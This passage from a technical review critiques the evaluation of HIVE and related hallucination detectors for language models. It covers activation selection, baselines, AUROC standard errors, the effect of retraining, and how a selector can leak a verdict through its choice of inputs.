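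If so, 9 of 60 "wrong" labels, or 15%, were mistaken. The overall error rate would be higher in the full datasets, where wrong labels are more common than in the balanced sample. On NQOpenLike, a question set based on Natural Questions, the judge marks about 83% of answers wrong, so about 12% of all labels could be mistaken, though this is a rough estimate from nine cases.

Systematic errors in the judge's labels are worse for training than random ones. If the judge tends to reject correct answers with unusual wording, the selector may learn to favour activations that reflect unusual wording. The AUROC wouldn't reveal this, because the test labels come from the same judge.

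Using labels for less of the training can limit the damage from labelling mistakes. *LLM Hallucination Detection via Low-rank Multilinear Decomposition* (2026) describes a method that learns to compress activations without labels and uses labels only to train a small classifier on the compressed activations. Labelling mistakes could still make the classifier less accurate, but they wouldn't affect which information the compression keeps.

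### TraceDet

Chang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *TraceDet*, also train a selector for diffusion language models, but theirs chooses only steps. It reads the entropy of the model's predictions instead of activations. If $p_t^i(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $i$ and step $t$, the entropy is

$$H_t(i) = -\sum_v p_t^i(v)\log p_t^i(v).$$

It is zero when the model puts all the probability on one token and high when the probability is spread across many. This gives one number per position and step, rather than the thousands in each layer's activation, so TraceDet can use every denoising step. Chang and colleagues report that traces built from token embeddings were very large and often made training numerically unstable.

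A transformer reads the whole series of entropies and gives each step a probability $p_t$ of being kept. Drawing a yes or no from that probability would block gradients in the same way as a top-K choice, so TraceDet uses a method called Gumbel-softmax. In its two-way form, it adds random noise to the log-odds and applies a steep S-shaped curve:

$$M_t = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\eta}\left[\log\frac{p_t}{1-p_t}+\log\frac{u}{1-u}\right]\right),$$

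where $u$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ is the curve $1/(1+e^{-x})$ and $\eta$ is a temperature. With $p_t=0.3$ and $u=0.8$, the result is 0.75 at a temperature of 0.5 and 0.995 at 0.1. The output is close to a yes or no at low temperatures but still changes smoothly with $p_t$. A classifier then judges the answer from the steps that remain.

TraceDet has no fixed K. Its loss includes a penalty based on the information bottleneck, the principle of keeping only as much of the input as the prediction needs:

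$$\beta\sum_t\left[p_t\log\frac{p_t}{\rho}+(1-p_t)\log\frac{1-p_t}{1-\rho}\right].$$

The penalty is zero when every step's probability equals the target share $\rho$. With $\rho=0.3$, a step with probability 0.9 adds a penalty of $0.79\beta$. The selector therefore gives a step a high probability only if doing so improves the classifier enough to outweigh the penalty, and the number of steps it keeps varies between answers. TraceDet did best with a target of 20–30%, or roughly 13 to 19 of 64 steps.

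Chang and colleagues compared TraceDet with a transformer that used every step. Averaged across three question sets and two generation lengths, TraceDet's AUROC was 72.0% for LLaDA and 80.8% for Dream, compared with 69.1% and 78.4% for the transformer. TraceDet did better in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Each test set had only 200 answers, which gives a standard error of about three points, so the consistency across comparisons is better evidence than any single gain. The results suggest that dropping steps can help, but they don't show that the learned choice beats a fixed one, such as the last 20% of steps.

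*TRE* (Weng, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed rule for the same kind of data. At each step, it adds up the entropies of only the tokens the model is settling at that step, then gives later steps more weight. The rule requires no training, and the paper reports that it performs competitively. *DynHD* (Qian, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the whole series and measures how far it departs from a learned reference curve for the question.

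HIVE's results include a baseline version of TraceDet that Zhao and colleagues rebuilt to read activations from the last eight steps, averaged over all layers. On Dream's TriviaQA answers, it reached an AUROC of 83.44%, nearly nine points below HIVE. The probe that trains HIVE's selector scored 84.77%. Neither the baseline nor the probe reads text, so choosing layer-step pairs may account for little more than one point of the gap, and most of the rest may come from the text and the much larger verifier.

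### Probes that read the whole grid

A transformer can also read all the layer-token pairs and learn how to combine them. In *Weakly Supervised Distillation of Hallucination Signals into Transformer Representations*, Salehmohamed, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) tested this on Llama-2-7B's answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. They kept activations from 32 layers and up to 96 tokens, or up to 3,072 pairs, and trained five probes on the same data, with labels from another language model. The table gives AUROC on 5,000 test answers.

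| How the probe combines the grid | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Averages everything | 0.744 |
| Averages the tokens in each layer, then scores each layer separately | 0.807 |
| Combines the layers at each token, then uses attention across tokens | 0.829 |
| Uses attention across all 3,072 places | 0.849 |
| Uses attention within each layer, then across layers | 0.858 |

Attention lets a probe compare places in the grid of layers and tokens, so it can learn to discount duplicates and detect changes from one token to the next. HIVE's scoring network can do neither. The two best designs performed about equally well, and their order reversed in cross-validation. Attention across all places at once compares about 9.4 million pairs, while the layer-by-layer version compares about 296,000. Salehmohamed and colleagues did not test a probe on a single well-chosen layer and token, so the results don't show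 how much of the grid a probe needs.

Running these probes took at most 7 ms per answer, compared with 4.3 seconds to generate the answer. Storage was a bigger burden, at about 25 MB per answer, or 264 GB for the 10,500 answers used for training and validation.

*ActMap* (Dardini and Calegari, 2026) reduces that burden by summarizing the grid instead of selecting from it. The method averages each activation down to 128 numbers and pools the layers into 32 rows. For each entry in the resulting 32 × 128 grid, it computes 12 statistics over the answer's tokens, such as the mean in each quarter of the answer, the last value and the overall trend. The result takes 96 KB per answer, regardless of the answer's length.

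They compared ActMap with ACT-ViT, a method from *Beyond Token Probes* (Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues, 2025) that treats the grid of layers and tokens like an image. Across three models and four tasks, ActMap averaged an AUROC of 0.825 and ACT-ViT 0.823, although ACT-ViT's input was 67 times larger. Simpler networks of similar size did about as well as ActMap's transformer, so the summary seems to matter more than the attention.

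| | HIVE | TraceDet | Full-grid probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | activations from the last eight steps | entropies from every step | activations from every layer and token, up to a length limit |
| Budget | exactly 16 pairs | a target share of steps | none |
| Considers places together | no | yes | yes |
| Final classifier trains the selection or weighting | no | yes | yes |

A small transformer could also read all of HIVE's candidate pairs, without any selection, and either judge the answer itself or pass a few summary vectors to the verifier. Dream's 224 pairs contain 28,672 activation numbers, fewer than the 49,152 in ActMap's summary. Zhao and colleagues compare ways of choosing 16 pairs, but none of their variants reads all the pairs separately.

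## Comparing selection rules at equal budget

Zhao and colleagues compared HIVE's learned selector with three simpler rules on Dream-7B's TriviaQA answers. Every rule passed 16 layer-step pairs to the verifier, all from the last eight steps. The researchers also tested two verifiers without activations. One, the text-only control, was trained on the question and answer alone, while the other was trained with activations. The test set had 13,973 answers, about 61% of them wrong.

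| What the verifier received | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs chosen by the selector | 92.36% | 95.37% |
| 16 pairs from the final step | 89.17% | 93.39% |
| 16 pairs spread evenly over the steps | 88.34% | 93.22% |
| 16 random pairs | 85.85% | 90.44% |
| Text only (the control) | 88.54% | 91.75% |
| Text only, after training with activations | 86.64% | 90.03% |

Learned selection had the highest AUROC and AUPRC. Its AUROC was 3.2 points above the final-step rule, 4.0 above even spacing and 6.5 above random choice. Among the simple rules, only the final-step rule had a higher AUROC than the text-only control, by 0.6 points. Even spacing had a slightly lower AUROC than the control, but its AUPRC was 1.5 points higher. This can happen because AUPRC depends more on the answers at the top of the ranking.

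Zhao and colleagues ran a smaller test on LLaDA-8B's answers to HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts.

| What the verifier received | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 pairs chosen by the selector | 90.94% | 96.48% |
| 16 random pairs | 84.86% | 90.73% |
| Text only (the control) | 89.21% | 94.73% |
| Text only, after training with activations | 85.71% | 91.42% |

### Why random activations score below none

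In both tests, the verifier had a lower AUROC with 16 random pairs than with no activations. This seems odd because random pairs come from the same model writing the same answer, so they should contain some evidence, and a verifier could ignore them if they didn't.

But the LLaDA verifier had no chance to learn to ignore them. Zhao and colleagues trained it on the selector's choices, then tested it on random pairs without retraining. When 16 pairs are drawn at random from 256 candidates, on average only one ($16\times16/256$) is among the 16 the selector chose for that answer. The other 15 may come from layers and steps that rarely or never appeared in training.

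Such pairs are hard for HIVE's encoder to read because it has to learn each layer's compressed activations separately, and because a step or layer embedding rarely used in training stays close to its random starting values. The encoder still turns an unfamiliar pair into a full-sized vector, which the verifier processes as evidence, so random pairs can mislead the verifier where an empty prefix would only leave out information.

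An empty prefix is unfamiliar too, and we can estimate the effect by comparison with the text-only control. On LLaDA, the control scored 89.21% and the verifier that had lost its activations scored 85.71%. Both read the same text, so missing information can't explain the 3.5-point gap. Apart from chance differences between training runs, the gap must come from training, because the control had learned to rely on the text while the other verifier had learned to rely partly on activations.

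Removing the activations lowered LLaDA's AUROC by 5.2 points, but a verifier trained without activations scored only 1.7 points below the one trained with them. For Dream, the two gaps were 5.7 and 3.8 points. Unfamiliar input therefore accounts for about two thirds of the drop from removing activations on LLaDA and one third on Dream.

### Testing with and without retraining

Researchers met the same problem when testing explanations of image classifiers. An explanation method ranks an image's pixels by importance to the classifier. A common test blanks out the top-ranked pixels and measures how far accuracy falls. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* that a classifier may fail on such images simply because it was never trained on images with blanks.

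They showed how large this effect can be by blanking out 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs at random. A standard ResNet-50 classifier's accuracy fell from 76.68% on the intact photographs to 0.5% on the altered ones. New networks trained on images with the same kind of blanks reached 63.53%, so more than four fifths of the original drop came from unfamiliar input rather than lost information.

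Hooker and colleagues also built a small artificial dataset in which unhelpful inputs seem important unless the model is retrained. A simplified version has three inputs and a hidden number $z$, and the task is to tell whether $z$ is positive:

$$x_1=\tfrac{z}{10}+\eta,\qquad x_2=\tfrac{z}{10}+2\eta,\qquad x_3=\eta.$$

Here $\eta$ is random noise, typically ten times as large as the signal $z/10$, and each input also has a tiny amount of its own noise. Input $x_3$ contains no information about $z$, but subtracting it from $x_1$ cancels the shared noise. A least-squares model trained on all three inputs relies almost entirely on $x_1-x_3$. If a tester then replaces $x_3$ with its average, the model is left with only $x_1$ and is right about 53% of the time. A new model trained on $x_1$ and $x_2$ uses $2x_1-x_2$, which equals $z/10$, and recovers nearly all the accuracy.

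A verifier may have learned to compare two particular layer-step pairs, so if a different selection rule supplies only one of them, that pair is of little use. A verifier trained on the new rule's pairs could find another combination that works just as well.

Retraining can mislead when the aim is to find out what a particular model relies on. *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (2025) argues that a retrained model can use leftover information that the original model ignored, so accuracy stays high even after the important inputs are removed. In HIVE, if layers 20 and 21 hold the same evidence, a new verifier could read layer 21 instead of layer 20. The test would then understate how much the original verifier depended on layer 20.

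This is not a drawback for a developer choosing between selection rules. If random pairs work as well as learned ones once the verifier has trained on them, the developer doesn't need a learned selector. Training a verifier for each rule shows which rule is better to build with. HIVE's LLaDA test instead changes the input to a fixed verifier, which shows whether that verifier depends on its usual activations.

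### The unclear status of the Dream variants

Zhao and colleagues say they retrained the text-only verifier for Dream. They don't say whether they retrained a verifier for the final-step, evenly spaced and random pairs.

The results suggest that the verifier wasn't retrained, at least for the random pairs. Random selection scored 0.8 points below an empty prefix on Dream and 0.9 points below on LLaDA, and the empty-prefix test certainly used an unchanged verifier. A retrained verifier would normally be able to ignore useless vectors and do about as well as the text-only control, but on Dream random selection scored 2.7 points below that control. This isn't conclusive, because extra inputs can also make training less effective. In Li and Zhu's tests, for example, HSRM did slightly worse when text was added to its activations.

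If the verifier was not retrained for each rule, the comparison favours rules that pick pairs like those it was trained on. The final-step rule may have beaten random choice because its pairs overlap more with the selector's usual choices, whether or not they contain better evidence. The true advantage of learned selection would also be smaller than the table suggests. A verifier trained on random pairs should score at least roughly as well as the text-only control, so the selector's lead over random choice would be at most about 3.8 points on Dream and 1.7 on LLaDA, instead of 6.5 and 6.1. Training on final-step pairs would probably also raise that rule's score and narrow the selector's 3.2-point lead over it.

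Some of the other scores for these variants are inconsistent with each other. Specificity is the share of right answers that the verifier doesn't flag, and balanced accuracy is the average of specificity and the share of wrong answers that it flags. Specificity, balanced accuracy and the proportion of wrong answers in the data together determine F1.

| Selection | Balanced accuracy | Specificity | F1 implied by these | F1 reported |
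|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 83.63% | 78.53% | 87.8% | 87.76% |
| Final step | 79.27% | 73.25% | 84.4% | 85.82% |
| Evenly spaced | 81.00% | 73.44% | 86.3% | 83.92% |
| Random | 77.73% | 66.59% | 84.7% | 83.05% |

Reported and implied F1 agree for the full system but not for the three variants, possibly because Zhao and colleagues used a different threshold for F1 than for the other two measures. A different threshold wouldn't affect AUROC or AUPRC, which don't use one. But the final-step rule beats even spacing on reported F1 and loses to it on implied F1, so F1 is a poor basis for ranking the simple rules.

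### The gain over text alone

The text-only control is the better-documented comparison. It uses the same Qwen model as HIVE's verifier, with the same labels, data splits, LoRA settings, training schedule and scoring method. It doesn't receive the activations, the selector's weights or the list of selected pairs. Zhao and colleagues trained one control for each of the six combinations of model and question set.

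| Model | Question set | Text-only AUROC | HIVE AUROC | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dream | HotpotQA | 89.42% | 91.76% | 2.34 |
| Dream | NQOpenLike | 83.61% | 85.74% | 2.13 |
| Dream | TriviaQA | 88.54% | 92.36% | 3.82 |
| LLaDA | HotpotQA | 89.21% | 90.94% | 1.73 |
| LLaDA | NQOpenLike | 81.11% | 85.71% | 4.60 |
| LLaDA | TriviaQA | 86.40% | 90.66% | 4.26 |

HIVE did better in all six, by an average of 3.15 points. This is good evidence that the whole system improves on a text-only verifier. It doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the selector, because the text-only verifier reads no activations at all. A verifier trained on activations from 16 sensible fixed places might gain nearly as much.

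HIVE's gain over a text-only verifier is closer to what a developer could expect in practice than its larger gain over random selection. Replacing the chosen pairs with random ones lowered the score by 6.1 points on LLaDA and 6.5 on Dream, while switching from a text-only verifier to HIVE would add only 1.7 and 3.8 points. The random-selection comparison gives the verifier different pairs from those it was trained on, which no developer would do.

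### Sampling error

A different set of test questions would have given a somewhat different AUROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for the standard error, which they developed for comparing methods of medical imaging. With $\theta$ for the AUROC, $n_w$ for the number of wrong answers and $n_r$ for the number of right ones, it is

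$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\theta(1-\theta)+(n_w-1)(Q_1-\theta^2)+(n_r-1)(Q_2-\theta^2)}{n_w n_r}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers both score higher than a randomly chosen right one. $Q_2$ is the probability that one wrong answer scores higher than two right ones. Anyone with the individual scores can estimate both directly. Without them, Hanley and McNeil suggest the approximations

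$$Q_1=\frac{\theta}{2-\theta},\qquad Q_2=\frac{2\theta^2}{1+\theta}.$$

These are exact if the scores follow a negative exponential distribution. Hanley and McNeil found that other common distributions gave similar or slightly smaller standard errors for AUROCs of 80% or more.

For Dream on TriviaQA, about 8,579 test answers were wrong and 5,394 were right. The final-step rule's AUROC of 0.8917 gives $Q_1=0.8046$, $Q_2=0.8407$ and $\theta^2=0.7951$, so

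$$\text{SE}\approx\sqrt{\frac{0.1+80.9+245.5}{46{,}275{,}126}}\approx 0.0027,$$

or 0.27 percentage points. The same calculation gives 0.27 for the text-only control, 0.22 for learned selection and 0.31 for random selection.

The two $Q$ terms contribute nearly all of this. AUROC compares each of the 8,579 wrong answers with each of the 5,394 right ones, for 46 million comparisons. One unusual answer affects thousands of these comparisons, and the $Q$ terms account for that dependence. If the comparisons were independent, the standard error would be only 0.005 points.

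For a difference between two AUROCs, the variances add up, minus a correction if both verifiers scored the same answers. Writing $s_1$ and $s_2$ for the two standard errors and $r$ for the correlation between the two AUROC estimates, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{s_1^2+s_2^2-2r s_1 s_2}.$$

The standard error of the difference between learned selection and the final-step rule is 0.35 points if the correlation $r$ is 0 and 0.25 if $r=0.5$. Zhao and colleagues don't report $r$, but the 3.2-point difference is at least nine standard errors in either case. The correlation matters more for whether final-step activations helped at all. Their 0.6-point lead over the text-only control is 1.7 standard errors if $r=0$ and 2.3 if $r=0.5$, and the usual threshold is about two.

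A test set of this size is more than large enough for most comparisons. Emir, Can and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, calculated how many cases a study needs for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between AUROCs of 0.80 and 0.82. When both tests score the same cases, the study needs 2,807 positive and 2,807 negative cases if the correlation between the scores is 0.3, and 909 of each if it is 0.8. The smaller figure may be the better guide here, because two verifiers with the same text and the same underlying model probably agree on most answers.

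The NQOpenLike test sets are much smaller, with 1,752 answers, about 300 of them right. HIVE's AUROC on Dream's NQOpenLike answers has a standard error of 0.94 points. If its errors and the text-only control's are uncorrelated, HIVE's 2.1-point gain over the control is about 1.5 standard errors of the difference, which is weak evidence on its own.

### Variation between training runs

Hanley and McNeil's formula covers only the random choice of test cases and treats Zhao and colleagues' verifier as fixed. But training also involves chance, because the encoder and the LoRA matrices start partly from random values and the training examples arrive in random order. A second training run with the same recipe would produce a verifier with somewhat different scores, and testing the first verifier on more answers would not show how different.

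Zhao and colleagues report single training runs, so their results don't directly measure how much scores vary between runs. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every condition because they expected retraining to give slightly different models. In their test with 90% of the pixels blanked out, they report a margin of 0.13 points around the five-run average. Li and Zhu's small verifiers varied more, with AUROC differences of 0.5 to 1.8 points between runs.

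HIVE's six gains over the text-only control give a rough check on how much results vary because of training. The gains range from 1.7 to 4.6 points, with a standard deviation of 1.2. Sampling error and real differences between the models and question sets also contribute to that spread, so the part that comes from training is probably smaller than 1.2 points. Based on that standard deviation, the average gain of 3.15 points has a standard error of about 0.5, so there is little doubt that it is real.

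The selection rules have no such replication. All four are compared only for Dream on TriviaQA, with one result for each. If chance in training gave the difference between two rules a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the selector's 3.2-point lead over the final-step rule would be 2.7 standard deviations instead of nine. That would still be fairly good evidence of a difference, but its true size could easily be two points or four. The 0.8-point gap between the final-step rule and even spacing would be too small to mean anything. If the variants all used the same trained verifier, differences between them would contain less training noise, but the comparison would then have the problem of unfamiliar input.

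### A fair protocol

In a fair test, each selection rule has its own verifier, trained from the same starting point with the same labels, data splits and amount of tuning. Every rule also chooses from the same candidate grid, which for HIVE covers the last eight steps. If one rule could also read the first 56 steps of Dream, the test would measure the effect of the larger grid as well as the effect of the selection rule.

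The rules also need exact definitions. Dream has 28 layers, so "final step only" leaves open which 16 of the 28 to read. Even spacing gives two pairs at each of the eight steps, but doesn't determine their layers. Random selection could mean one set for all answers or a new draw for each, and these are different tests. With one set, the verifier can learn what each place means, but the result depends on a lucky or unlucky draw. With a new draw each time, luck averages out over thousands of answers, but the verifier has to learn to read all 224 places. Zhao and colleagues don't specify these details. One possible set of definitions for Dream is:

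| Rule | Pairs passed to the verifier |
|---|---|
| Final step | step 64, layers 13 to 28 |
| Evenly spaced | steps 57 to 64, layers 14 and 28 at each |
| Random, static | one random set of 16, with several sets tried |
| Random, per answer | a new random set of 16 for each answer |
| Best static set | the same 16 for every answer, chosen with labelled training data |
| Learned, per answer | the selector's top 16 for each answer |

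The best static set is the most important baseline missing from HIVE's comparison. A selector can help by learning which pairs are useful in general or by identifying which are useful for a particular answer. The three simple rules do neither, so beating them doesn't show whether choosing anew for each input matters. A developer could build a static set from the 16 pairs that the trained selector picks most often on the training answers, then train a new verifier on those. If that verifier did as well as HIVE, the system wouldn't need a selector.

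Hooker and colleagues included a similar baseline in their image tests, a simple filter that ranks pixels by how sharp an edge they lie on, without using the classifier. They also tested random rankings, and several popular explanation methods did no better than these. Comparing the methods only with one another could not have shown this.

The test should also cover several values of K. All the rules are identical at K = 0, where the verifier reads only text, and at K = 224, where it reads every candidate. Learned selection can help only between these values, and a single result at K = 16 doesn't show how quickly the advantage disappears. If 32 static random pairs did as well as 16 learned ones, the random rule would need a longer prefix but would capture only a seventh as many activations as learned selection. HIVE reports no results for other values of K. Testing high values would require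 dropping the list of selected pairs from the verifier's output.

For a related reason, Hooker and colleagues varied the share of pixels they removed. If several inputs contain the same information, accuracy may not drop until all of them are removed, so a test that removes only one share of the pixels could miss the drop.

Each rule needs several training runs, and each run for the learned rule should train a new selector as well as a new verifier. If the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of 1.2 points, averaging five runs per rule reduces that standard deviation to about 0.5. More runs don't reduce the sampling error, because every verifier is tested on the same answers, but that error is already small for TriviaQA.

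Training and testing one HIVE verifier took Zhao and colleagues roughly 30 to 120 hours on one GPU. At one value of K, five runs each for the six rules and the text-only control would therefore take 1,050 to 4,200 GPU-hours, compared with about 420 to 1,140 for all of HIVE's main experiments. A developer could save time by comparing values of K with a small probe and training the full verifier only at K = 16. If only a few extra runs were possible, it would be best to train verifiers on the best static set and on final-step pairs, the rules a developer would most plausibly use in place of the selector.

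## Checking that the gain comes from the selected activations

A learned selector can improve a verifier even if the activations it selects are not useful. HIVE's selector scores all 224 of Dream's candidate layer-step pairs before it chooses 16, so its choices may differ between right and wrong answers. A verifier that is given the positions of the chosen pairs can learn to predict whether an answer is right from those positions alone. Training a new verifier for each selection rule avoids the problem of unfamiliar input, but it also gives the verifier a chance to learn this shortcut.

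### A verdict hidden in the choice

Suppose a verifier can read only one layer of a three-layer model. Layer 3 shows whether the answer is wrong, while layers 1 and 2 contain only noise. The selector reads all three, then picks layer 1 for every wrong answer and layer 2 for every right one. The verifier receives the activations from the selected layer and the layer's number. After training, it flags every answer for which the number is 1, and its AUROC is 100% even though the activations it receives are noise.

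This selector would do very well in an equal-budget comparison, even though the activations it passes on are worthless. A verifier that always reads layer 1 would score 50%, and one that reads a random layer for each answer would score about 78%, because it gets layer 3 a third of the time.

Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, define this problem, which they call encoding. A selection encodes if knowing which inputs the selector chose helps to predict the label beyond what the values of those inputs show. With $S$ for the chosen places and $h_S$ for the activations there, this means

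$$\Pr(\text{wrong}\mid h_S,\ \text{selector chose } S)\ \neq\ \Pr(\text{wrong}\mid h_S).$$

If half of all answers are wrong and $S$ is layer 1, the left side in the example is 100% and the right side is 50%. A choice of 16 pairs from 224 can encode about 80 bits, which is more than the one bit needed for a verdict.

The verifier's accuracy in the example is still genuine. The selector doesn't see the label of a new answer, so whatever its choice conveys must come from the activations. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023), in *Don't be fooled*, prove that a selection made without the label can't, on average, predict the label better than the full input does. The reason is that for any input $x$ and any prediction $q$ computed from it,

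$$\mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}[\log q(y)]\ \le\ \mathbb{E}_{y\mid x}[\log p(y\mid x)].$$

A developer who only wants accurate scores could therefore use such a system. But its accuracy would not show that one layer's activation is enough, or that layers 1 and 2 contain the evidence. The developer would also be running a large verifier partly to decode a verdict that a small network had already computed.

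### The same problem in explanations of classifiers

L2X and INVASE are methods for finding which parts of an input matter to a prediction. Each trains a selector to pick a few parts of each input, together with a predictor that sees only those parts. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) showed that the selector can make the prediction itself and pass it to the predictor through its choice of parts.

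Their clearest example uses MNIST, a set of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits. L2X identified 96.0% of the digits from one pixel per image. A single pixel's value can't show which digit an image contains, but the selector can reserve a different pixel for each of the ten digits, so that the pixel's position identifies the digit.

Retraining the predictor on the selected pixels, as Hooker and colleagues did, doesn't expose the problem, because the new predictor also learns to infer the digit from which pixels were selected. Jethani and colleagues instead trained an evaluator, EVAL-X, on random subsets in which each pixel had a 50% chance of appearing. Which pixels appear is then unrelated to the digit, so EVAL-X can't learn to make that inference. They then tested EVAL-X on the pixels each selector chose. They also built REAL-X, a selector that trains with a predictor of this kind.

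| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's score fell almost to the 10% expected from guessing. Part of these drops may come from unfamiliar input, since EVAL-X trained on images with about 392 visible pixels each and almost never on images with only a few. This hardly affects the L2X result, because a single pixel couldn't have identified the digit anyway, but it makes INVASE's 50.3% harder to interpret.

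A selector can also pass on part of the evidence in this way. Jethani and colleagues used artificial data in which one input acts as a switch that determines which of the other inputs affect the label. A selector can use the switch to choose the relevant group but leave the switch out, because the predictor can infer its setting from the group chosen. L2X included the switch in 24% to 62% of cases, depending on the dataset, and REAL-X always included it. In a language model, a selector could similarly use an activation that distinguishes questions about dates from questions about people to decide which layers to read, without passing that activation to the verifier.

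EVAL-X doesn't catch every form of encoding. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes a text selector that chooses words by how strongly they are associated with the label the model has already predicted. With longer selections, EVAL-X's accuracy rose to 92.5%, the same as the original model's. The selected words themselves reveal the predicted label, because the selector leaves out words that point the other way. A verifier's selector could similarly classify an answer as wrong and then pass on only the activations that support that classification.

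### How HIVE could pass on a verdict

Zhao and colleagues train HIVE's selector together with a probe, much as L2X trains its selector with a predictor. The probe's input includes the step and layer embeddings, so the probe can learn from the selector's choice of step-layer pairs. The verifier can also learn from this choice, through its own embeddings, the weights and the list of pairs in its prompt.

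HIVE's selector scores each pair separately, which limits what its choice can convey. It couldn't learn the code in the three-layer example, because the noise at layer 1 contains no information about layer 3. But it could learn a partial version. Suppose layer 1 always scores 0, while layer 3 scores 1 for wrong answers and −1 for right ones. The selector then picks layer 3 for wrong answers and layer 1 for right ones. For every right answer the verifier receives noise, but it can infer from the choice of layer 1 that layer 3 scored lower.

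The weights depend only on the scores of the chosen pairs, so they can't carry information about the discarded ones. But they do give the verifier a summary that the selector computed from the chosen activations.

The selector's probe reaches an AUROC of 84.77% without the text, so a verdict of some quality exists before the verifier runs. Simply adding that verdict to a text-only verifier's score might account for HIVE's whole gain. If both scores follow normal distributions with equal spread for right and wrong answers, an AUROC of $A$ corresponds to a distance of $d=\sqrt2\,\Phi^{-1}(A)$ between the two averages, measured in standard deviations, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The best weighted sum of the two scores has

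$$d^2=\frac{d_1^2+d_2^2-2r\,d_1d_2}{1-r^2},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the scores within each class. The text-only control's 88.54% gives $d_1=1.70$, and the probe's 84.77% gives $d_2=1.45$. With $r=0$, the sum would reach an AUROC of about 94%. With $r=0.23$, it would match HIVE's 92.36%.

The real correlation is unknown and could well be higher, and if it is, the sum would do worse than HIVE. A developer could check this in minutes by fitting a logistic regression to the two scores on validation data. If the regression matched HIVE, the 16 vectors in front of the text would be unnecessary.

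### The shuffled prefix and the missing embeddings

Zhao and colleagues' ablations on Dream's TriviaQA answers provide some relevant evidence.

| What the verifier received | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Full HIVE | 92.36% | 95.37% |
| No layer embeddings | 91.43% | 94.88% |
| No step embeddings | 90.93% | 93.69% |
| Shuffled prefix | 88.57% | 90.75% |
| Text only (the control) | 88.54% | 91.75% |

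The shuffled prefix has the usual 16 vectors, but they no longer match the answer. With it, the verifier's AUROC is almost the same as the text-only control's, so the gain doesn't come merely from having 16 extra vectors. But this doesn't show which part of their contents matters. If each answer received another answer's prefix, as seems likely, the shuffle replaced the activations, steps, layers and weights together, so a verifier that relied on a code would also have lost its advantage.

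Zhao and colleagues don't say whether they also shuffled the list of pairs in the prompt, or whether they retrained the verifier. They probably did retrain it, because the verifier in this test scored 1.9 points higher than the unchanged verifier with no prefix, and misleading evidence should make an unchanged verifier do badly. If they retrained it and each answer kept its own list, the verifier had the chance to learn a code from the list but gained nothing from it, which would be good evidence against encoding. If the list moved with the prefix, the result has no bearing on encoding.

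The embedding results are also ambiguous. Without step embeddings, HIVE kept 63% of its gain over the text-only control, and without layer embeddings it kept 76%. These embeddings could convey a verdict, but they also help HIVE interpret the activations. Zhao and colleagues removed only one kind at a time, and the list in the prompt may have supplied the missing information. Both drops are small enough that chance in training may explain part of them.

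Random selection doesn't settle the matter either. It replaces useful activations with less useful ones, but it would also scramble any code.

### Separating the choice from the activations

The quickest test needs no language model. For each answer, the developer records the selector's choice as a row of 224 zeros and ones, one for each pair, then trains a small classifier to predict from these rows whether the answer is correct. Zhao and colleagues already store the chosen steps, layers and weights, so this would take little work. An AUROC near 50% on new answers would mean that the choice of pairs reveals almost nothing about correctness, at least to a classifier of this kind. A high AUROC would show that the choice alone predicts correctness, but not that the verifier uses this information.

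The developer could test how much the verifier gains from knowing which layers and steps were selected by training a verifier with every activation set to zero. It would still receive the text, the list of selected layer-step pairs, and their embeddings and weights. If it scored about 92%, the selection and weights could account for HIVE's gain. If it scored about 88.5%, the gain would depend on the activations. A second run without the weights would show how much they contribute.

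Swapping activations between answers would test the existing verifier without retraining. The developer keeps an answer's text, chosen layer-step pairs and weights, but replaces its activations with those from the same 16 places in another answer. The verifier is using the activations' contents if its score changes, and relying on the text, the choice of pairs or the weights if the score hardly changes. Each replacement comes from the correct layer and step, so the input would be less unusual than a random selection, although the activations wouldn't match the text.

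Jethani and colleagues' remedy would also suit HIVE. Instead of training one verifier per selection rule, a developer could train a single verifier on random sets of 16 pairs, redrawn for each answer, and compare all the rules on it. Because the training sets would be random, the choice of pairs would give the verifier no code to learn. The verifier would also be tested on sets of the size it was trained on, unlike the single pixel in the MNIST test. However, a verifier trained to read any of the 224 pairs may read each one less well, so its scores would probably understate what a specialized system could achieve.

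The same idea could prevent a code from forming. The developer would train HIVE's small probe on random sets of layer-step pairs, freeze it, and then train the selector to find the pairs that help the probe most. Jethani and colleagues found that training the predictor first worked about as well as training it alongside the selector.

A static set avoids encoding altogether. If every answer uses the same 16 pairs, the choice can't reveal anything about a particular answer.

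### Position as a shortcut

Activations can also work well because they reflect something much simpler than evidence of an error. In *Robustness of Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied captions that six models wrote for 5,000 photographs, and tried to detect objects that a caption mentioned but the photograph didn't contain. Models invent more objects towards the end of a caption, so the researchers tested a baseline that uses only the position of the object's word.

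| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Entropy of the next-word prediction | 71.9% |
| Position in the caption | 79.7% |
| Position divided by caption length | 80.5% |
| PAS (attention to earlier caption words) | 81.2% |
| SVAR (attention to the image) | 81.3% |

SVAR was the best of the five methods that use a model's internal signals, but it beat the adjusted position by less than a point. On LLaVA-1.5-13B, the adjusted position beat all five.

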